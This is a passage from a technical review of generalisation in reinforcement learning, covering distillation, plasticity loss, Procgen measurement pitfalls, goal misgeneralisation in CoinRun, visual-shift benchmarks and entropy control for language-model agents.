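ITER's success does not prove that early training had harmed generalisation, because distillation can also improve a network trained on unchanging data. A teacher's probabilities also carry more information than a single correct answer. Igl's group avoided this second problem in their image experiment by giving the student only the teacher's chosen label for each photograph. The student matched the test accuracy of a network whose early training had been normal. This is unsurprising, since the teachers labelled about 99.8% of the training photographs correctly, so the student was in effect starting afresh on good data. The result does confirm that the fault lay in the teachers' weights and not in the labels they gave the training photographs.

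Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, blame temporal-difference learning, in which a value function learns from its own estimate for the next state. They describe the error in a value function as a sum of patterns across the states. A smooth pattern changes little from one state to the next, and a jagged one changes a lot. In a simplified model with a table of values, the error in pattern i after training time t is

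errorᵢ(t) = errorᵢ(0) · e^( −t · (1 − γλᵢ) )

where λᵢ is close to 1 for a smooth pattern and can be as low as −1 for a jagged one. With γ = 0.99, the exponent's rate is 0.01 for the smoothest pattern and 1.99 for the most jagged, so the agent corrects the jagged error about 200 times faster. A network that fits jagged patterns first may learn to treat each state separately, almost like a lookup table, and then has little to carry over to new levels.

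Lyle and colleagues measured how far an update for one state changes a network's predictions for others. In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's updates affected other states less as training went on. They then trained PPO on ten levels of each Procgen game and distilled each finished policy once into a fresh student network. The student's generalisation gap was no larger than the teacher's, and its held-out return was clearly higher in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. Lyle and colleagues credit the removal of both temporal-difference learning and moving targets, but because the student's training lacked both, the experiment cannot show which mattered.

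### Ensembles of distilled policies

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that does not depend on the teacher's history at all. They consider tasks with a symmetry, such as a robot arm that should move in the same way relative to its target however the whole scene is rotated. The agent trains on a few rotations and must cope with all of them. If N students learn separately from the same teacher and the agent averages their outputs, then, with high probability,

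best possible return − ensemble's return ≤ K · ( κA + B/√N )

Here κ measures how far a new rotation can be from the nearest training rotation, and K, A and B are constants that depend on the task, the networks and the data. More varied data reduce the first term, and more students reduce the second. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and a teacher that acts perfectly on its training levels. The limit may also be too loose to be much use for predicting actual returns, so the experiments matter more.

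In the robot-arm task, a single student trained on four rotations had a test return of 0.78. Averaging 10 students raised this to 0.86, and averaging 100 raised it to 0.98, while training return stayed at 1.17. Doubling the training rotations to eight helped more than averaging 100 students, raising a single student's test return to 1.11. With only two rotations, a single student's test return was 0.39.

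Varied data from the same levels can also help. In a version where the arm's starting pose differed between levels, adding experience from random poses raised test return from 0.39 to 0.49.

The researchers also tested the method in Four Rooms, where the theory's assumptions mostly fail. Their teacher was a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go, which begins each episode with a period of exploration. The teacher scored 0.92 on training levels and 0.74 on held-out ones. Ten students, trained on the teacher's actions from a similarly wide range of starting points, also scored 0.92 on training levels but did significantly better than the teacher on held-out ones. Collecting the extra data took about 12% as many steps as training the teacher.

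This is a gain in generalisation, since training return did not change. But it combines the effects of new weights, averaging and a fixed, varied dataset. Weltevrede and colleagues did not compare teachers with different early training, so their results neither confirm nor rule out legacy features.

### When a network stops learning

A network may also lose some of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some researchers use the term for a loss of generalisation and others for a reduced ability to improve on the training data. The CIFAR-10 networks had not lost plasticity in the second, narrower sense, because they fitted the full training set almost perfectly.

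Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for both kinds of loss in PPO agents. They trained agents in ten rounds on CoinRun and on a grid world where the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. In one experiment, they replaced all 100 levels each round with new ones from the same generator. An agent that kept its weights between rounds did worse than one that started each round with random weights, even on the levels it was training on.

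In another experiment, each round added 100 new levels to the old ones, much like the growing set of photographs. In the grid world, earlier training now helped on the training levels, but held-out return was worse than with a full reset. The reset agent had only the last round to learn all 1,000 levels, while the other had trained for ten rounds. This is the most direct evidence from reinforcement learning that early training on a small set of levels can help an agent learn and still harm its generalisation.

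The remedies that worked kept the whole network close to its starting condition. One of them, soft shrink and perturb, makes a tiny change after every update:

θ ← (1 − β)θ + βθ_new

where θ_new is a fresh set of random weights and β is one millionth. Resetting only the final layer did not work, which fits the view that the fault lies in the encoder. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, restored learning on the training levels but had inconsistent effects on held-out return.

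Juliani and Ash also found that agents with more inactive units tended to generalise worse. This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 evidence against inactive units being the main cause, but it is only a correlation, and the two studies used different networks and tasks.

Other image experiments also distinguish fitting the training data from generalising. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that methods for speeding up learning on the training set did not raise test accuracy in networks first trained on part of the data. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), dropout raised test accuracy by 10.9 points in networks first trained on 10% of the data and by 10.1 points in fresh networks. Dropout therefore improves generalisation with or without early training, and does little to undo the specific harm early training causes.

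### Stalled agents that can still learn

An agent can also stop improving while its network remains able to learn. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trained PPO to control 512 different simulated robot bodies. Some agents stalled because each round of PPO changed the policy too much in response to noisy data, so it kept jumping around a good solution. When the researchers kept the policy closer to its earlier versions, the stalled agents started improving at once and eventually did as well as agents trained that way from the beginning. The stalled agents' early training had therefore done no lasting damage to their performance on these tasks.

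Collecting more data per update also helped. In Kinetix, a suite of generated physics puzzles, agents trained in more than a million parallel environments kept improving for up to a trillion steps. Beukman and colleagues studied only tasks with frequent rewards. They also drew their test tasks from the training distribution, so they did not test whether the recovered agents had a smaller generalisation gap.

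A policy that becomes too certain can cause similar trouble. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO with continuous actions, where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's actions. It proves that, under certain conditions, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpest curvature of the objective in proportion to 1/σ². Halving σ can therefore make the curvature four times as sharp, so that a learning rate that used to work becomes too large. In the paper's experiments, several known remedies for plasticity loss worked partly by keeping σ from collapsing. This is another reason to keep policies random, but it concerns the ability to learn new tasks, not performance on held-out levels.

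*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) shows that agents that store old experience train on their oldest experience far more often than on recent experience, and that resetting the network does not correct this. PPO avoids this imbalance because it discards each batch after a few passes. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents that store old experience lose the most plasticity very early in training, and lose more when their observations are noisy. Full resets also cause a sharp drop in performance, according to *AltNet* (2025), which ITER avoids by distilling the old policy first.

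No single cause explains all these cases. Grieco's group write that there is no consensus on what causes plasticity loss, and that many proposed causes have known counterexamples.

### How both sides can be right

Staged training gives its best results on tasks that an untrained agent can hardly begin. In the game Frogs, agents that started on the hardest levels never won, so they had no good policy to generalise. In *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents, training on easy, then medium, then hard tasks nearly doubled performance on the hard ones, compared with training only on hard tasks with the same amount of data. In such cases, the benefit of learning the task at all can far outweigh any harm to the features.

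An agent gains less from early help if it can learn the task without it. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that a curriculum improved performance in two walking tasks but not in the navigation task Point Goal. In supervised learning, *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) similarly found that starting from an already trained network helped when labelled data were scarce but harmed generalisation when they were plentiful.

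The two sides have also tested different kinds of early training. The harm appears most clearly when a network sees a small set of examples over and over. Progressive PCG, which raises the difficulty after each win, generates a new level for every episode, so the agent has no small early set to memorise. Prioritised level replay does repeat levels, but it draws them from the full training set. Neither method necessarily produces the narrow features that came from training on a growing dataset.

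Even a growing dataset does not always harm generalisation. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) compared thousands of ways of ordering images and found that adding them in random order worked as well as, or better than, adding them by difficulty, and that any benefit came from the growing size of the set. This conflicts with the CIFAR-10 result from the same year unless the outcome depends on other training settings, as the 2025 work on learning rates suggests. Starting with easy examples did help when training time was short or the data were noisy.

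The evidence therefore suggests that early training on a small, repeated set of levels can harm generalisation, but that varied easy levels are harmless and sometimes essential. A designer who needs a narrow first stage could train in stages and then distil the result into a fresh network.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Existing studies change several things at once. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) partly shows how to design a better test. It kept the tasks and training settings fixed and changed only their order, including one sequence that began with the longest task. A full experiment would also have to vary the amount of early data and how the agent relearns.

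Suppose agents have 1,000 training levels of known difficulty. In the early phase, they train on levels from one of three sets: the easiest 500, the hardest 500 or a random 500. For each set, half the agents train on all 500 levels and half on only 50 drawn at random from it, which makes six groups. A seventh group trains on all 1,000 levels from the start. Every agent then spends the same long final phase on all 1,000 levels, with the same number of steps and updates and the same learning rates. Comparing the easy, hard and random groups that had the same number of early levels shows the effect of order, and comparing 50 levels with 500 shows the effect of the amount of early data.

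To isolate relearning, the experimenters would treat each finished agent in three ways. They would train one copy further, distil another into a network with random weights, and distil a third into the network saved at the end of the early phase. Both students would learn from the same fixed data for the same number of updates, but only one would start with the old features. The main explanations predict different results:

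| Explanation | Undistilled agent after only 50 early levels | Students that do better on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy features | Normal return on training levels, low on held-out levels | Those with random weights, especially after only 50 early levels |
| Distillation helps by itself | Normal return on both | Both kinds, by a similar amount in every group |
| Lost ability to learn | Low return on both | Those with random weights, because the others struggle to imitate the teacher |

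Adding a temporal-difference loss for some of the students with random weights, on the same data, would also test the 2022 explanation. The experiment would need a game that PPO can learn from any of the starting sets. In a game like Frogs, agents that began with hard levels might never earn a reward, so their low held-out return would not be evidence about their features.

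## Whether the measured gains are gains in generalisation

Many of the remedies raised training return as well as held-out return. A designer who only wants a better agent can ignore this, but it matters for explaining what causes the generalisation gap. If a method simply makes the agent learn faster, its gains are not evidence that overfitting, overconfidence or poor exploration caused the gap.

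In 2023, Jiang and colleagues defined an algorithm as generalising better than another if it has a higher return on held-out levels after the same amount of practice on the training levels. This is a sensible way to choose an algorithm, but under it every improvement in learning counts as an improvement in generalisation, so the definition cannot help decide between the diagnoses.

### What a smaller gap can mean

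A random policy has no generalisation gap because its actions don't depend on the training levels. A method can therefore shrink the gap by making the agent worse. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports Procgen returns that include examples of both this and real improvement. ExpGen explores when its policies disagree, IDAAC separates the policy from the value function, and LEEP combines four policies trained on different levels.

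| Game and method | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Maze, ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| Maze, IDAAC | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Heist, PPO | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Heist, ExpGen | 9.4 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| Miner, PPO | 11.3 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Miner, LEEP | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

IDAAC had the smallest gap between training and test return in Maze, but only because its return on the training mazes was lower. It did no better than PPO on new mazes. LEEP had a smaller gap than PPO in Miner because it hardly learned to play the game at all.

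ExpGen's result in Maze is much better evidence of generalisation, because nearly all the improvement was on held-out levels. However, the highest possible return in Maze is 10, so even a faster learner could have improved only a little on the training levels.

In Heist, ExpGen raised the return by 3.3 on training levels and by 5.0 on held-out levels. The larger rise on held-out levels suggests that better training was not the whole cause, but a skill learned through better training could also help more on unfamiliar levels. Comparing agents at the same training return would help to separate better training from better generalisation, but Procgen experiments usually fix the number of training steps instead.

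The most convincing evidence of a gain in generalisation is a lower training return together with a higher held-out return, because faster learning cannot produce that combination. Trumpp and colleagues found this when they narrowed a layer of IMPALA-CNN, as did Weltevrede and colleagues when they added Explore-Go to PPO in Four Rooms.

### Sampled actions, likeliest actions and random play

In September 2026, Keshari re-examined how researchers measure generalisation on Procgen, using eight games with 200 training levels and 100 held-out levels. For each game, Keshari trained three PPO agents with each of two encoders, running all six for 8 million steps.

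Keshari compared these agents' scores with those of a random policy, measured on the same levels and separately for training and held-out levels. Procgen's usual scale instead uses a fixed minimum score for each game, taken from an agent trained without seeing the screen. In Heist, the random policy scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, so even random play can have a small gap by chance.

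Each agent was tested in two ways. In sampled testing, the agent draws each action from the policy's probabilities, as it does in training. In greedy testing, it always takes the most likely action. The table shows the average held-out returns.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
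| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

The same Miner networks scored five times the floor with sampled actions and about half the floor with greedy ones. In FruitBot, however, greedy testing gave higher returns for all six agents, so no single correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

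A greedy agent can do worse than chance by getting stuck. If it slightly prefers a move that leads nowhere, it will make that move every time, whereas a random agent will eventually move away and may reach the goal. Another possible cause is that Procgen has several actions with the same effect. Suppose a policy gives each of three "left" actions a probability of 0.2 and "up" a probability of 0.3. The agent goes left 60% of the time if it samples its actions, but always goes up if it acts greedily.

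To test this second explanation, Keshari added the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the most likely. This changed the choice on 38% of steps in Miner, 61% in CoinRun and 73% in Heist, but did not raise held-out return in any of them. Getting stuck is therefore the more likely cause. The test was imperfect, because the groups sometimes seem to have included actions with different effects. In StarPilot, where grouping should have made little difference, return fell from 17.89 to 14.70.

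Sampling added fewer points on held-out levels than on training levels, 5.3 against 6.3 in Miner and 2.4 against 3.3 in Heist. The randomness seems to have made up for an unfinished policy on both sets of levels, rather than helping the agent cope with new levels in particular.

How agents choose actions during testing also changes the gap between training and held-out scores. In Heist, the gap was 1.54 with sampled actions and 0.71 with greedy ones. The smaller gap does not show better generalisation, because the greedy agents scored only 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on held-out ones, both far below random play.

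### Longer training and a different encoder

Keshari then trained agents on three of the games for 25 million steps.

| Game | Steps | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 8 million | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| StarPilot | 25 million | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 |
| FruitBot | 8 million | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 |
| FruitBot | 25 million | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 |
| Heist | 8 million | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
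| Heist | 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The generalisation gap grew in all three games, but for different reasons. StarPilot agents improved a lot on new levels and even more on training levels. FruitBot agents became worse on new levels, which is ordinary overfitting. Heist agents learned a good deal about their training levels, but none of it carried over to new ones. A Heist level gives a reward of 10 if solved and 0 otherwise, so the agents' scores mean they solved about 30% of new levels, compared with about 32% for random play.

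The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, and updated the policy 381 times instead of 1,953. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of run length.

Some published comparisons in Heist look less informative given this floor. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* reports held-out returns between 2.4 and 3.5 for PPO, PPG, PLR, IDAAC and the automatic version of DrAC. These are close to Keshari's floor of 3.15, though the comparison is only approximate because that floor comes from a different set of levels. Differences within this range are therefore poor evidence that one method generalises better than another. LEEP (4.5) and ExpGen (7.4) are more clearly above chance.

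Keshari's comparison of encoders had the same weakness. It compared IMPALA-CNN with a feature pyramid network, which combines coarse and fine features from different depths of the encoder. After 25 million steps in Heist, the pyramid network's gap was 1.06 points smaller, a statistically significant difference. But both networks' returns on held-out levels were close to the floor, so there was no evidence that either could play new levels.

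In StarPilot, the pyramid network again had the smaller gap, but only because its training return was lower. Held-out returns were about the same.

The choice of test levels could also change a conclusion. Procgen picks them at random unless the experimenter fixes the seed. Across three random sets of test levels in Heist, the p-value for the difference between the encoders' held-out returns ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

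### Entropy spread over identical actions

Choices among actions with identical effects made up much of the entropy that Keshari measured, from 32% in Dodgeball to 66% in FruitBot and Miner. An agent has no reason to prefer one of these actions to another. To find them, Keshari saved 400 situations from each game, tried every action in each situation, and compared the screens, rewards and endings over that step and the next four, in which no input was given.

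Merging duplicate actions can make a policy look less random. Miner's policy has an entropy of 2.08, equivalent to an even choice among eight actions. After merging identical actions in each situation, its entropy is 0.72, equivalent to an even choice between two. Heist's policy remains quite random after the same correction, falling from the equivalent of thirteen actions to about five.

Researchers sometimes treat high entropy as a sign that a policy has not finished learning. By the thresholds Keshari chose, six of the eight games would show this sign, but in four of those six the agents clearly outscored random play on held-out levels.

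Experiments that change the entropy bonus and measure held-out return are still valid, since they don't depend on how anyone interprets the entropy. Explanations based on entropy readings alone are doubtful, especially when they compare games with different numbers of useful actions.

### What twelve codebases measure

Keshari also inspected the released code of twelve earlier Procgen projects, including IBAC-SNI, DAAC, PLR, EDE and Impoola. Eleven of these projects test agents on held-out levels, and all of them sample actions from the policy when testing policy-gradient agents. This choice isn't explicit in the test code of nine projects, because three inherit it from a default setting and six reuse the sampling step from training.

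Those six also report a running average over recent episodes, collected while training continues. These episodes come from several versions of the policy, so the average is not the return of any single agent. However, the code measures training and held-out return in the same way, so the gap between them is still a fair comparison. Keshari found no errors in the published numbers.

Mismatches can still arise when one paper reports results from another. The tables in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* list PLR's return in StarPilot as 2.6 on training levels and 27.9 on held-out levels. An agent should not do ten times better on levels it has never seen, so the two figures probably come from different measurements.

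Keshari's study also has limits. Keshari, an independent researcher working alone, wrote the analysis plan after seeing some initial results. The study covers only PPO on half of Procgen's games, and six agents per game were too few to determine whether BigFish and BossFight were above the floor. Most runs had about a third of the usual training. Sampled and greedy testing differ most for policies that still spread probability over several actions, so the differences may be smaller in well-trained agents, although they persisted in Heist after 25 million steps.

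Random play is also a weak baseline. Dodgeball agents beat it with a score of 1.09, but an agent that could not see the screen scored 1.5, which is Procgen's minimum for that game.

### Do the remedies share a cause?

Combining methods is another way to find out what they do, since remedies for separate faults should help more together than either does alone.

In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues combined data augmentation, batch normalisation and an L2 penalty on 500 CoinRun levels. The held-out score was only slightly higher than with one method alone, and they suggested that all three address similar causes of overfitting. Adding randomness to other methods also had little success. However, these tests were brief, and settings that work well separately may be too strong in combination.

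ExpGen and IDAAC combined much better in 2023. The table gives held-out returns from *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*.

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Climber | 5.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

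In most of these games, one of the two methods accounts for nearly all the gain, and combining them does about as well as using that method alone. This suggests that different games expose different faults. It is weaker evidence that a single agent has both faults at once. Climber is the most likely example of an agent with both, since the separate gains over PPO were 2.9 and 0.5 and the combined gain was 4.1.

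IDAAC and ExpGen may combine well because IDAAC changes how the networks train, while ExpGen changes what the agent does during the test. PLR and DrAC also worked well together, and PLR affects which levels the agent trains on, while DrAC affects how the network trains. By contrast, augmentation, batch normalisation and L2 penalties all act on the same network during training. Their gains could well come from addressing the same problem, which neither the choice of levels nor exploration during the test addresses.

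### When the coin moves

Held-out levels from the training generator share every regularity that its designers built in. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to reach the coin and an agent that has only learned to run to the right will earn the same reward on every level, including the held-out ones.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication of this result.

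The raw score can hide the failure, because an agent running past may touch the coin by accident. In another paper on the problem, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline agent (55.50%). A shortage of training levels is unlikely to explain the failure, since 100,000 is more than six times the largest fixed set in the 2019 CoinRun experiments.

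The policy and the value function of Langosco and colleagues' agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

Misgeneralisation fell sharply when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A maze agent was harder to correct. It kept running to the corner where the cheese usually was until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area.

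Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels can tell the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best possible return, and

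α ≤ ε

then training may stop at that agent. With exceptions on 1% of levels and an agent at 98% of the best return, for instance, the wrong goal is good enough. The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it will, and the 2% result in CoinRun shows that networks sometimes do better.

One way to discourage an agent from learning the wrong goal is to train it on levels where its regret is high, as PAIRED and robust PLR try to do. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on the levels that expose it. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is provably also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal when levels that exposed it were rare. The regret-based methods were more robust but still failed in some cases.

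This remedy needs a generator that can produce the exceptions and a reward that is correct on them. The standard CoinRun generator never moves the coin, so no method of choosing among its levels would help. Ordinary regularisation is also unlikely to help, because "run right" is a simple rule that works on every training level, and penalising memorised detail or complexity does not discourage it.

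### Changing one visual feature at a time

Procgen's held-out levels usually differ from the training levels in both appearance and layout, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (*KAGE-Bench*, 2026) built a platform game whose appearance they could change without changing the rules, physics or rewards. They chose 34 pairs of training and test conditions, each differing in one visual feature, and trained ten PPO agents for each pair for 25 million steps.

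| What changed in the test | Success, training appearance | Success, new appearance | Loss of distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's appearance | 76% | 60% | 2% |
| Distracting figures | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Colour of the platforms | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Lighting | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% | 12% |

With image filters, agents travelled almost as far as before but rarely finished, so a score based on distance would not have shown most of the failure. Return can also mislead, because some pairs had a small gap only when agents failed under both conditions.

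An agent that always ran right and jumped, whatever was on the screen, succeeded 59% of the time. It succeeded clearly more often than the trained agents did with new backgrounds, platform colours, lighting or filters, although the constant jumping greatly reduced its return.

Agents trained on a black background lost 98.9% of their success rate when the background became purple, lime or indigo. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 18.8% with the same new colours. As with the moved coin, the agents needed training that varied the feature that would later change.

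Cherepanov and colleagues recorded each agent's best score during training, separately for each condition. Choosing the best moment by test score makes the agents seem better than they would be in use. The pairs came from a pilot study with the same kind of agent in one simple game, so the ranking of the visual changes might differ with another agent or game.

Augmentation reduced the problem but did not remove it. Covering parts of the screen with coloured rectangles improved results on seven of the eight hardest pairs. With seven distracting figures that looked like the player, success rose from 6% to 34%, but with every hue shifted, it rose only from 1% to 3%. Agents trained on randomly cropped and resized screens hardly learned the game, probably because they needed exact positions to time their jumps.

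## Whether the findings hold for language-model agents

In each turn, a language-model agent writes some reasoning and then a command, such as a search query or "open fridge", and the environment returns a new observation. Reinforcement learning can greatly raise the agent's score in its training environment but improve it little elsewhere. This looks like the problem in Procgen, but the policy has already learned from a huge amount of text, and that changes which explanations and remedies apply.

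### What a pretrained policy changes

A Procgen agent picks from 15 actions, while a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of around 150,000 and may write thousands of tokens before it receives any reward. Many different texts also lead to the same command, so the randomness of an agent's wording is a poor measure of the randomness of its behaviour. Procgen's duplicate actions cause a similar problem.

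Two of the remedies for game agents are largely unavailable for language-model agents. One is changing the architecture, which is mostly settled before reinforcement learning begins because changing it would usually mean repeating the pretraining. The other is distilling the agent into a network with random weights, which would discard the pretraining.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of PPO without a value function. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, often eight, and every token in attempt i receives the advantage

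Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean of the group's returns ) / ( standard deviation of the group's returns )

The case for separating the policy from the value function is that the value function can memorise how long each training level takes. This does not apply to an agent trained without a value function. But if all eight attempts at a task succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

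The tests for language-model agents also differ. New tasks in the same environment correspond to held-out levels, but many researchers also test agents in entirely different environments, with other commands and kinds of observation, which is much more demanding than a new CoinRun level. They mostly report test scores without training scores, so their results rarely include a generalisation gap in the usual sense.

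### Training in one environment and testing in five

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each agent trained in one of five text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA requires answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting Minecraft items, ALFWorld is a simulated household, and BabyAI is a grid world described in words. The table shows the 7B model's test scores, averaged over eight attempts per task.

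| Training environment | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SearchQA | TextCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.56 | 67.00 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 28.59 |
| ALFWorld | 92.00 | 72.91 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 34.31 |
| BabyAI | 28.13 | 88.79 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 16.75 | 80.33 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 47.07 |
| TextCraft | 31.50 | 77.95 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 38.30 |
| WebShop | 24.13 | 79.21 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 86.50 |

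The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Training on ALFWorld, for example, added 65.44 points on ALFWorld and an average of 3.13 in the other environments. More than half of the total gain in unfamiliar environments came from tests on BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step. Without those tests, the average gain in unfamiliar environments drops to about 1.7 points.

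Some skills did carry over between environments. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details.

The agent trained on BabyAI had the worst result, with its WebShop score falling to 10.25. Xi and colleagues suggest that it came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions and could not produce valid commands without one. That would be similar to the failure of the CoinRun agents, which ran to the right because the coin was always there. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, so dependence on the list cannot be the whole explanation.

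Another language model sorted the agents' failures into eight types. In every environment, more than 10% of failures were cases of "confirmation bias", where the agent settled on an answer and did not check it. In one SearchQA example, an agent trained on ALFWorld kept sending almost the same query, even though its earlier failures were in its context. This fits the view that policies become too certain, but a count of failures in trained agents cannot show that training caused the overconfidence.

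### Why the entropy bonus fails with a large vocabulary

If overconfidence is the fault, an entropy bonus is the obvious remedy. It is much harder to use with a vocabulary of 150,000. Suppose one token is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. With N tokens and a bonus of weight k, the agent does best by giving the good token the probability

p = e^(1/k) / ( e^(1/k) + N − 1 )

At a weight of 0.1, the good token's probability is 99.9% with 15 actions but only 13% with 150,000, because the useless tokens each get a tiny probability but together get most of it. Halving the weight to 0.05 brings the good token back to 99.97%, so the range of weights between a bonus that does almost nothing and one that ruins the policy can be very narrow.

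*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* describes a training run in which a model's entropy grew out of control. By step 40, the probabilities for the first token of an answer were almost uniform across the vocabulary, and the model wrote meaningless strings. After training, nearly every position in an answer had high entropy, whereas before training only a few did, often at words such as "Then" or "Once" that set the direction of the next step.

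Long outputs make matters worse. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, point out that if the bonus moves a share ε of the probability to invalid tokens at each step, the chance of writing T tokens without one is

(1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 37% for 1,000 tokens and 2% for 4,000. It is pessimistic, since a model can sometimes recover from a bad token, but their experiments support the general point. They trained a 1.5B model on mathematics problems with different limits on answer length. A small bonus helped when the limit was 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried hurt performance at 4,096 tokens or more. In Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the score by 30.0 points with a limit of 32 tokens, and by 64.1 points, to zero, with a limit of 512.

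Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a limit on how much return the bonus can cost:

best return − agent's return ≤ ε² / (2λC) + λ · T · ln( |A| / |A*|^(1/T) )

Here ε measures how far training is from convergence, λ is the weight of the bonus, C depends on the policy, T is the maximum length of an answer, |A| is the size of the vocabulary and |A*| is the number of best answers. A larger bonus helps optimisation, which reduces the first term, but introduces more bias, which increases the second. The bias grows with the vocabulary and the length, and shrinks if many answers are equally good. This is only an upper limit, but Shen found the same pattern in an artificial task with 100,000 actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

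The right coefficient for the entropy bonus also depends on the training data. For *Magistral*, Mistral's account of its first reasoning models, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B model with the same coefficient on each of two datasets. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was only mathematics, but exploded when the data also included programming. An agent that moves between shops, kitchens and search engines has even more varied training data, so a fixed coefficient is unlikely to work well.

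### Other ways to control entropy

Rastogi and colleagues at Mistral dropped the entropy bonus and changed PPO's clipping instead. With the usual upper bound of 1.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.012, but can raise another's from 0.9 to 1, so the bound limits only the less likely tokens. They raised it to between 1.26 and 1.28, adjusting it during training to keep entropy steady. They also made the model's output more random by telling it to "be as casual and as long as you want", a method with no counterpart in Procgen.

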